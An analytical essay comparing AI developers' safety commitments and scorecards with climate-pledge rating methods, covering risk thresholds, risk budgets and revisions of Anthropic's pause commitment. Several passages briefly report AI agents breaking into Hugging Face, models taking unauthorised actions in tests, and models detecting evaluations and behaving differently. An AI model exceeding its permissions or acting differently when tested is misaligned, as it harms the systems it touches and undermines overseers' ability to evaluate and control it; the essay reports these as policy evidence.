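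The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios pointed out that several members of its panel share its concerns. One reviewer leads a group that advocates AI regulation. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but people who already think the industry is reckless may grade it severely. The low grades would be more persuasive if the panel included some sceptics of catastrophic risk.

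These ties are mostly to causes, whereas SBTi's conflict of interest is financial. Conflicts of interest in AI testing look more like SBTi's. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of the outside experts who test their models, and the latest survey covers such ties. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reported doubts about the independence of outside evaluators as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with them. A scorecard that gives companies credit for outside testing can therefore give them credit for hiring friendly testers.

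The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. Agreement among the three raters is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they had worked separately.

### Have companies changed because of their grades?

Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He said more than half of them completed the latest one, after little or no interest at first. Tegmark has an obvious interest in believing this, and a company can answer a survey without making its models safer. xAI answered earlier surveys but not the latest one.

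The best documented improvement may be in whistleblowing policies, which the institute has graded repeatedly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full policy. By June 2026, Anthropic had also done so, and Google DeepMind and Meta had shared details through the survey or published related policies. The index may have helped, but OpenAI published its policy only after journalists revealed how severely it restricted criticism of the company, so bad press was at least as important. A good policy also doesn't guarantee good practice. The reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former director from criticising it.

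Under its current framework, Anthropic promises an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures. This could be a response to SaferAI, which had criticised the industry for lacking independent checks, or equally to new laws. Illinois has passed a law requiring independent audits, and California requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own. In the same period, four leading companies weakened their promises to pause development, despite years of grading.

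Nobody appears to have tested the effect of these scorecards with a comparison group, and doing so would be difficult because the raters grade nearly every leading developer.

Better evidence exists on the related question of whether companies act when outsiders find problems in their models. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports. Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

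A response counted only if the company described a particular fix, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding that prompted it. Companies may have fixed other problems quietly, so the 86% is an upper limit on how often they did nothing. Still, if companies seldom respond visibly to a specific flaw in a specific model, a C- for governance is unlikely to change their behavior much.

### What the scorecards leave ungraded

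Here is roughly how the scorecards divide up between wording, ambition, action and results, including one scorecard that has nothing to do with commitments:

| Scorecard | Wording | Ambition | Action | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| The Midas Project | Yes | Barely | Yes | No |
| Stelling and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| AI Lab Watch | No | No | Yes | No |
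| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Artificial Analysis | No | No | No | Partly |

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests models directly. It combines five evaluations of whether a model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones, including when users use common tricks to get around its refusals. The Future of Life Institute uses similar tests in its current harms domain, along with a record of serious incidents. These measures capture some results, but a model that refuses today's harmful requests may still be dangerous in other ways. Neither rater tries to determine whether a commitment made the model safer.

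Current grading covers ambition least. Stelling and colleagues come closest to grading it because they compare frameworks with an outside standard, but that standard mostly concerns which procedures a company should have. It doesn't specify how dangerous a model may become before those procedures must stop it.

OpenAI and Anthropic would both get full marks on a checklist that covered only whether a company has set a numerical threshold for catastrophic harm, even though OpenAI's threshold in dollars is at least a hundred times Anthropic's. In the Future of Life Institute's evidence, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of Anthropic's documents counts a risk as systemic if it could kill more than 50 people in a single incident or cause $1 billion in damage. The definitions serve somewhat different purposes, so they don't show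 that Anthropic is the more cautious company.

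## What could stand in for a temperature limit in AI?

Anyone who calls an AI commitment too weak has to say what it falls short of. Climate raters can point to the temperature limit, which gives them:

- an agreed goal, because governments signed up to it
- a measurable quantity, tonnes of greenhouse gas
- contributions that add up, because a tonne of CO2 has the same effect wherever it comes from
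- a way to divide the total among countries, using cost models or principles of fairness

None of these is perfect. Governments never agreed on how to share the effort, and modellers had to reinterpret the 1.5 °C limit once the world was about to pass it. So a benchmark for AI could be useful even if it were rough. But each candidate so far lacks at least one of the four, and most lack several.

### The company's own words and its peers

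The simplest benchmark is what the company itself promised. Wang and colleagues used this benchmark to grade companies on the White House commitments. The signers have already agreed to the text, and outsiders can check whether they have complied with much of it. But this benchmark can't show that a company promised too little.

Comparing a company with its peers, as Stelling and colleagues do with their peer ceiling, partly avoids this problem. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That works for trains because existing trains are safe, but nobody has shown that the best current practice in AI is safe enough.

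Several companies also measure their own risk against their peers, by how much danger a new model adds to what is already available. This can hide a gradual increase. If each new model adds 10% to the existing risk, every release looks minor, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls this a "boiling frog" problem and notes that companies use different baselines. Some compare a new model with their own previous one, and others with competitors' models or with what people could do without AI.

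A developer can also use the baseline as an excuse to weaken its safeguards. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause.

### Numbers from aviation and nuclear power

Older industries have numerical limits on risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For each nuclear plant, British regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

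Regulators set these limits, not airlines or power companies, so the limits have some public authority. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly chance that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. British limits for transporting dangerous substances treat a chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations set that threshold at 1 in a billion. A rater who used the Swiss threshold would be 100,000 times as strict as one who used the British threshold.

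Aviation's units don't transfer easily either, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. At one failure per billion flight-hours, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would average one such failure every 20 years. If a regulator allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per conversation, and people had a billion conversations a day, the limit would permit about one catastrophe a day.

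A limit also reflects what society gets in return for the risk. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh one expected death, and used companies' revenue to estimate the benefits. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not capture benefits such as scientific advances.

### A risk tolerance for AI

AI could use a risk tolerance, which is the largest chance and size of harm that a developer, or society, will accept. It would let a company compare different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, in the same units. It would also make it harder for the company to decide that a risk is acceptable only after seeing the estimate. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk tolerances but think regulators could most legitimately set them.

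AI companies have barely started to define how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on this, and the highest score was Meta's 22%. xAI wants to prevent misuse that would cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but its framework doesn't specify how unlikely such an event must be. None of the other companies combined severity and probability either. Without a probability, a reader can't tell whether a company would accept a 1% chance of killing thousands of people or only a one-in-a-billion chance.

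The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk that each leading company may create in a month, for example at 1%, as judged by outside assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines such caps mathematically and finds a trade-off between risk and delay. If safety research is slow, a developer must wait longer before it can continue within the cap. A regulator therefore can't guarantee both a maximum risk and a maximum delay without knowing how productive safety research will be at worst.

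A cap on each company's risk also does little to limit the total risk. A company that took a 1% risk every month would have an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year. If five companies did so independently, the chance that at least one would cause such a catastrophe would be about 45%. That is the most the example cap would permit, not a forecast, but it shows why somebody also has to set a limit for all the companies together.

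### Shared capability thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, so setting one doesn't require estimating the probability of harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve companies' frameworks. If companies had a shared set of thresholds, a rater could use it to judge whether a company's own threshold was too high.

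Companies' current thresholds differ in ways that are easy to miss. In the versions METR compared, OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons depended on how much more a model helps novices than the tools available in 2021. Meta's threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If several rival models could already help a novice make a weapon, another equally helpful model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies also differ in how often they test and how large a buffer they leave between test results and thresholds.

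*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for common thresholds. It proposes minimum thresholds, and any company could set stricter ones. The lowest threshold for cyberattacks would apply to a model that can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The first models to do so were both released in April 2026. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten in the later of two evaluations.

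Anyone can understand that test, and an outside body can run it. But a model may fail with a small computing budget and succeed with a larger one, so Anterola and colleagues fix the budget at 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. They also try to stop one lucky run from deciding the result by applying the threshold only if the lower end of a statistical confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. With the interval they chose, however, one run can still decide the result, because any success puts the lower end above zero. One success in ten runs, for example, puts it at about 0.3%.

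They had less success elsewhere. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to justify any number. For AI that automates AI research, they would look for a break in the trend of AI progress instead of estimating harm.

If companies or governments adopted shared thresholds, raters would have an agreed standard but nothing like a global budget. Ten models just below a threshold don't add up to one model above it, although together they may be more dangerous than one.

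Governments can measure, add up and limit training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, much as they can with tonnes of CO2. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties that would regulate models above a compute threshold. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. Better algorithms would also make any fixed threshold obsolete, since developers would need less compute to build an equally dangerous model. Compute also doesn't measure a company's safeguards. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to decide which models need a closer look.

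### Security levels and legal minimums

Security levels grade how well a company protects its model weights against increasingly capable thieves. RAND, an American research institute, developed a widely used set. Google DeepMind's framework links RAND's levels to what its models can do. For this, Stelling and colleagues gave it one of only two scores above zero for measurable security standards. OpenAI got 10% for its description of how much security would be enough, and Anthropic did not define the security it would require at its next safeguard level.

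These levels would suit a rater well because they describe a state of protection that an auditor can test, and a rater could require a higher level for a more capable model. But they cover only theft, so a company could guard its weights perfectly and still let any customer use the model to plan an attack.

California's SB 53 provides another minimum. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Elected lawmakers chose these figures, which gives them more authority than figures chosen by a rater. But they define only severity. The law requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify such risks, but doesn't set those thresholds. It penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but, as Anterola and colleagues point out, not for missing a common standard. A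 company could therefore comply with a very permissive framework.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes a little further. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, though they choose the levels themselves. They must also leave a safety margin for mistakes in testing and for later improvements to the model.

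### What the company would have done anyway

Raters could also compare a commitment with what the company would probably have done without it. This measures depth rather than ambition, and it is very hard to do for AI. Companies that didn't sign at Seoul can serve as a rough comparison. Stelling and colleagues observe that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a safety framework, while twelve companies that signed did. But this comparison has the same selection problem as studies of SBTi's members, and some of the signers had frameworks before the summit.

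A rater could at least check what a company was doing before it signed the commitment. But a promise to continue an existing practice still matters if the company would otherwise have stopped, and past behaviour can't show whether it would have.

The table compares all the candidates. The judgments are rough, and no published comparison uses these four tests.

| Candidate | Agreed? | Measurable? | Adds up? | Divides the effort? |
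|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment's text | By its signers | Partly | No | Same duties for every signer |
| Best practice among peers | No | Yes, from documents | No | Same standard for all |
| Aviation or nuclear limits | Only in those industries | Poorly for AI | Roughly | No |
| Numerical risk tolerance | No | With very large errors | Roughly, if risks are independent | Only with an added rule |
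| Shared capability thresholds | Not yet | For some dangers | No | Same threshold for all |
| Training compute | No | Yes | Yes, but the total isn't a measure of risk | By size of model |
| Security levels | Used by some companies | Yes, with an audit | No | By capability of model |
| Legal minimums | Where the law applies | Severity only | No | Heavier duties for large developers |
| Conduct without the commitment | No | Barely | No | No |

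### A risk budget for five developers

Only a numerical risk tolerance could work much like a carbon budget, with a total amount of acceptable risk, a share for each developer, and a clear result when a developer exceeds its share. Such a system is still far off, as an invented example shows.

Suppose governments agree to tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year. Five companies develop the most capable models, and each gets an equal share of this risk budget, or 1 in 50,000. Independent analysts can only narrow their estimate of one developer's risk to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

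| Estimate the rater uses | Yearly risk | Compared with the developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the range | 1 in 1,000 | 50 times as high |
| Average of the two ends | About 1 in 2,000 | 25 times as high |
| Middle on a logarithmic scale | About 1 in 32,000 | 1.6 times as high |
| Bottom of the range | 1 in 1,000,000 | One twentieth |

The same evidence is consistent with every rating from excellent to terrible. Climate Action Tracker grades the middle of a range when the uncertainty comes from data, but here the two ways of finding the middle give results that differ by a factor of about 16.

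A rater could require the developer to show that it is within its share. If the true risk were at either the low or the high end of the range, the rater would have to be more than 98% sure it was at the low end before the expected risk fitted the developer's share. Such a strict test may be sensible when the risk is a catastrophe, but every developer would probably fail it at present, so it wouldn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

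National emissions inventories contain errors too. For CO2 from fossil fuels, the error is typically a few percent in countries with good statistics, though it is much larger for methane and land use. If a country's reported total could be wrong by 10% in either direction, its highest plausible figure is about 1.2 times its lowest, compared with 1,000 times for the developer. An error of 10% might move the country into the next grade up or down.

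The budget must also cover the right dangers. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three, which let operators offset a higher risk from one hazard with a lower risk from another. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a risk budget for the data, hardware and models within an AI system, notes that the system can likewise stay within its total while one component exceeds its own limit.

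If five companies each have an independent 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is almost exactly 1 in 10,000. But if they all train their models in similar ways, the same hidden flaw could affect every model and cause the same catastrophe. In the extreme case, the total risk would be only 1 in 50,000. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks mostly don't explain how to combine even the different risks from one model.

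### When one careless developer is enough

Climate Action Tracker can give a country's effort a temperature by estimating how much the world would warm if every country did the same. For AI, this method can be badly misleading. Suppose four developers each have a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, and a fifth has a risk of 1 in 1,000. If all five were as careful as the first four, the total yearly risk would be 1 in 200,000, but it is about 1 in 1,000, or 200 times as high. If one of the careful developers eliminated its risk, the total would fall by only 0.1%.

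Large emitters also produce most of the world's emissions, but a rater can see which countries they are. A country that produces 1% of emissions can't cause most of global warming by itself, whereas an AI developer with 1% of the market might be able to cause a catastrophe.

Deliberate misuse makes this worse because attackers can choose which model to use. If five models could each help a terrorist build a biological weapon and only four have excellent safeguards, the terrorist will use the fifth, and strengthening the safeguards on the other four would do nothing. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least careful participant determines how well everyone is protected. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all acknowledge some version of it in their frameworks.

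Not every AI risk works this way. If a company loses control of a model during training, its own precautions matter most. Damage from cybercrime adds up more like emissions, because many separate attacks each cost money. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and calculate how much a model with advanced hacking skills might add. To keep the extra yearly damage below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would get from a public release.

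That number is uncertain, even though it looks like something a rater could use. The $500 billion estimate could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion, which would change the 1.5% to about 7.5% or 0.75%. Many of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, and they take the $1 billion from SB 53, where it refers to a single incident rather than a year's total. Even so, the result is far more precise than anyone could expect for the risk of losing control of AI.

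The "same effort" test is still useful for weakest-link risks because it can reveal a bad rule, though it can't predict how safe the world will be. A company that lowers its safeguards whenever a competitor does may be right that its own contribution is small, but if every company followed that rule, all would end up with the safeguards of the weakest. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar outcome if companies factor in their competitors' expected recklessness when judging their own risk.

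### Should more capable developers owe more?

Under many ideas of climate fairness, countries that are rich or have polluted a lot should do more. Many AI laws and proposals similarly put heavier duties on the developers of larger models. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk and regulates them more strictly. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would allow models above 10²³ operations only in a joint international laboratory and ban any above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

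These rules are mainly about danger, not fairness. A more capable model can do more harm, so it needs stronger safeguards whoever owns it. A fair-share standard would also specify how much of a common burden each developer should bear.

Dividing the imaginary budget equally would give a start-up the same allowance as OpenAI. Dividing it in proportion to compute, which resembles grandfathering in climate policy, would let the largest company be the most dangerous. Setting stricter limits for richer companies would be closer to most ideas of climate fairness, but it would give a small developer with a dangerous model more freedom to cause harm.

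Larger countries can make up for a poor country's extra emissions by cutting more themselves, but other developers can't make up for a pandemic that a small developer's model helped somebody start. So it makes more sense to share the costs of safety than to relax the standard. Large developers could pay for testing and security that smaller ones can't afford, much as rich countries pay for emissions cuts elsewhere. Past responsibility could count too, because a company that has published the weights of a dangerous model can't recall them, and the risk persists as CO2 does in the atmosphere. These ideas extend the climate analogy and are not published proposals.

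Experts agree at least somewhat on who is responsible for AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents assigned primary responsibility for most risks to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned comparatively little to companies that provide computing infrastructure. These findings don't show how to divide the burden among developers.

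### Are the risk estimates getting better?

Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. Researchers have since made these estimates more systematic. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides a scenario into steps, estimates how often each succeeds without AI, and uses models' test results to estimate how much AI helps. Analysts can then combine the estimates for each step into an overall estimate of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack and compared estimates made by people with estimates made by language models.

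Such models help analysts who disagree about the total see whether they differ over the number of attackers, their chance of success or the damage they would do. New evidence about one step can improve the whole estimate. Companies accept some level of risk whenever they release an AI model, whether or not they calculate it. Publishing even a poor estimate lets outsiders challenge that decision.

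But dividing a problem into steps doesn't remove the uncertainty. If an attack has five steps, and the chance of success at each is somewhere between 70% and 90%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is anywhere from 17% to 59%. According to Anterola and colleagues, a panel of human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the cyberattack scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business.

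Cybercrime is also one of the easier cases because it happens all the time. For loss of control, there are no past catastrophes to learn from, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that precise-looking scores can hide how little anyone knows. Similarly, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimates for rare disasters may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. It recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds with generous safety margins.

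Expert surveys provide numbers that are hard to use in a risk budget. The 272 experts surveyed thought that even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective safety measures, each of 24 AI risks would still have more than a 5% chance of being catastrophic. That is far above what a nuclear regulator would accept. A budget of 1 in 10,000 is already hopeless if the experts are right, and their estimates are a poor way to measure compliance if they are wrong.

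Measuring the risk can also change the result. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this. Power stations don't react to inspections in this way, though their owners might cheat. AI companies have a similar incentive to produce low risk estimates if a high one would stop a release.

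Koessler and colleagues' compromise is still the most practical use of a risk tolerance. A company or regulator would choose the tolerance, use it to work out which capabilities require which safeguards, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. The risk estimates behind the thresholds would not have to be exact. A rater could check whether the company had explained each step, even if nobody could confirm the final probability. Part of Stelling and colleagues' benchmark scores companies on how well they show that their thresholds and safeguards together keep risk within their tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest on this part, with 50%, and half of the companies scored 10% or less.

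## Which climate rating techniques work on AI commitments without a shared target?

Some climate rating techniques don't need a temperature limit. A rater can check a promise's wording, compare it with an earlier version, or look at what its maker did, even if nobody has agreed how much risk is acceptable. Six of these techniques produce quite different grades when applied to an AI developer's promise to pause development or deployment if a model's safeguards fall short. Nobody appears to have published such grades for pause commitments, so the rules and results here are only illustrative.

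### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, that version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

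Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, made the promise much narrower. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, requires a delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
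- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. In other cases Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument is stronger for misuse than for the danger of losing control of a model during training.

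Critics saw Anthropic's new policy as a retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. But he credited the company for admitting this openly, which he thought was better than quietly breaking the promise later.

The table compares Anthropic's old and new promises with the frameworks its main rivals published in 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced theirs.

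| Framework | Promise | Role of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Might require less if a rival develops dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Delay for "highly capable" models in two situations | Both situations depend on competitors |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safeguards before release at "High" capability, and during development at "Critical" | May require less if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
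| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | General release only after a company body approves the safety case | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |
| Meta (February 2025) | No release at "high" risk, and no further development at "critical" risk | "Critical" means that the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |

Exceptions for competitors were common before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and Anthropic's earlier promise included one. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic made that exception the main rule.

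A few months later, companies began pausing training anyway. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By September it had resumed most of this training, but some environments were still paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

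On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company would hold back its latest model for six weeks and limit employees' use of it, because the company's filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Version 3.4 didn't clearly require either pause.

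### A design checklist

Like the Net Zero Tracker, a rater could list the features that a credible promise should have and count how many are present. Here is a possible checklist for a promise to pause:

| Feature | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Names the capabilities that trigger it | Yes | Yes |
| Covers both development and deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Names who decides | Yes | Yes |
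| Explains what must happen before work resumes | Yes | Yes |
| Provides for public outside review of the risk assessment | No | Yes, in some cases |
| Applies whatever competitors do | No | No |
| Total | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The new policy scores higher, even though it requires a pause in far fewer situations. Both versions fail the last test, the old one because it had an exception for careless competitors and the new one because it applies only when no such competitor is close.

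The rater could replace the last item with a stricter one, such as whether the promise still applies when one close competitor has weak safeguards. That would help, but companies can also word their commitments to score well on the checklist. If it gives the same weight to naming a decision-maker, which takes almost no effort, as to stopping a training run, which may be a large sacrifice, it will reward companies for making the easier improvement.

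The checklist is still useful for finding omissions. For example, if a framework doesn't specify when work can resume, a company can call a two-day interruption a pause.

### The weakest reading

When a government promises a range of emissions cuts, Climate Action Tracker usually grades the weaker end. The equivalent for AI is to list the plausible readings of an ambiguous commitment and grade the one that requires the least. For version 3.4, a rater can ask what Anthropic must do in different situations if its safeguards fall short:

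| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and no competitor is close | Yes, while it is clearly ahead |
| Competitors are close and all have strong safeguards | Yes, until it matches them |
| Competitors are close and at least one has weak safeguards | No |
| It can't tell how good its competitors' safeguards are | Not clearly |
| Its model is dangerous but not "highly capable" | No |

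The promise therefore rates as weak, because it doesn't apply in the situation Anthropic considered likely. In the last row, Anthropic promises to maintain certain protections, such as those against biological weapons, but it doesn't promise to delay if they fail. "Strongly consider" adds little on this reading, because executives could consider a pause and decide against it.

The trigger is ambiguous too. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had published a document about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it believed had not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both can be true, since the document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's expected progress.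 But the policy applies the words "highly capable" to models, so on the weakest reading, the filing doesn't make any existing model highly capable and triggers few immediate duties.

This technique can make almost any promise seem to require nothing. Every framework relies on words such as "adequate" and "strong", and a hostile reader can always imagine a company that calls its safeguards adequate when they aren't. If the rater accepts such readings, every company gets the lowest grade.

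A better rule would count only readings that the company could defend in public. The rater could ask the company which reading it intends, publish the answer and grade the commitment on that reading. Anthropic has responded to this sort of question before. Readers of version 3.0 couldn't tell whether its threshold referred to doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, released less than six weeks later, specified the pace of progress.

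The Tracker also avoids marking a government down for the analysts' own uncertainty. Similarly, a rater who doesn't know how far ahead Anthropic is has reason to report a range of grades rather than assume the worst.

### Conditional and unconditional promises

Climate Action Tracker grades countries' conditional and unconditional pledges separately. A rater of AI commitments could likewise give one grade for what a company promises to do regardless of others and another for what it promises to do if they cooperate.

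This technique fits pause commitments best because competition is companies' main reason for qualifying them. It also describes Anthropic's change more precisely than "retreat" does. The old policy contained a mostly unconditional promise to pause. The new one has no unconditional promise to pause, but it unconditionally commits Anthropic to publishing risk reports every three to six months and maintaining certain protections. Its conditional promise is fairly demanding, but applies only to highly capable models.

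Sometimes a commitment's definition of the danger contains a hidden condition. Meta's 2025 text had no clause that let the company relax its safeguards if a rival did, but its "uniquely enable" test depends on what rival models can do. A rater who looked only for the word "competitor" would miss this condition.

Separate grades work less well when nobody can check the condition. A poor country can show whether it received climate finance, but Anthropic would need to know how capable its rivals' unreleased models are and how well those rivals protect them. It concedes that it will often lack enough information. If a company alone decides whether the condition is met, it may never have to act on a generous conditional promise.

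Companies that make conditional promises can also end up waiting for each other. Suppose three companies each promise to pause if the other two do. They all keep their promises if all three pause, but also if none does. If one company makes no promise, it releases the other two from theirs. A rater who graded each company separately could give those two good conditional grades without noticing that neither will ever have to pause.

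A rater can fix this by grading the promises together as well as individually. It could ask which companies would have to pause if every developer's safeguards failed, and whether any company would have to pause first. Climate raters don't have quite this problem, since one country's emissions cut still helps if another does nothing. A common verification body could help AI companies meet the conditions attached to their promises, and Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the industry's pace.

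### Promise and practice, with the poorer deciding

Climate Action Tracker grades targets and policies separately, then averages the grades. A stricter rule for AI would use the lower of the two grades as the overall grade. A company would then get a low grade if it wrote a demanding framework but ignored it, or if it made a weak promise but paused once when that was convenient.

Anthropic's promise under version 2.2 was fairly strong, but there seems to be no public case of it forcing a pause, so the company's practice is hard to grade. There is some evidence on smaller duties, because the company reported in October 2024 that it had completed one set of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic (2026) still publishes this account in its version history, along with its judgment that the lapses posed minimal risk.

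Anthropic's promise is weaker under version 3.4, although its practice looks better. The company paused some training in the summer, held back a model in November, and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Teams had to meet certain security criteria before they could return to their old jobs. The promise decides the grade because it is the poorer of the two.

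That may seem unfair to a company that stopped when it didn't have to, but the company can choose not to stop next time, and outsiders would have no broken promise to point to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the summer pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety while preparing for trillion-dollar stock offerings.

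The rule is harder to defend when a company that pauses without promising to gets the same overall grade as one that neither promises nor pauses. A rater should therefore publish separate grades for promises and actions, and use the poorer one only as the headline grade.

The larger difficulty is observing what companies do. Outsiders usually learn about a pause from the company, sometimes weeks later, and they rarely learn about occasions when it decided not to pause. Suppose one company's safeguards fell short twice and it paused both times, while another's fell short ten times and it paused twice. Outsiders would see two pauses at each company, even though the first paused every time and the second only 20% of the time. To tell them apart, a rater would need a list of every time a safeguard failed an internal test, and no company promises to publish one.

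### Each revision against the last

The Net Zero Tracker now compares old and new versions of companies' climate targets. A rater of AI frameworks can do the same, marking whether each change strengthens, weakens or only clarifies a commitment. Anthropic makes this unusually easy by publishing old versions of its framework, a log of changes and, for most of its recent revisions, a marked-up copy.

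Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The changes don't all go in one direction:

- Version 2.0 added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also doubled the time between comprehensive tests from three months to six, and dropped a specific safety margin between test results and dangerous capabilities.
- Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests in advance.
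- Version 2.2 narrowed a security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.
- Version 3.0 made the pause conditional and introduced regular risk reports.
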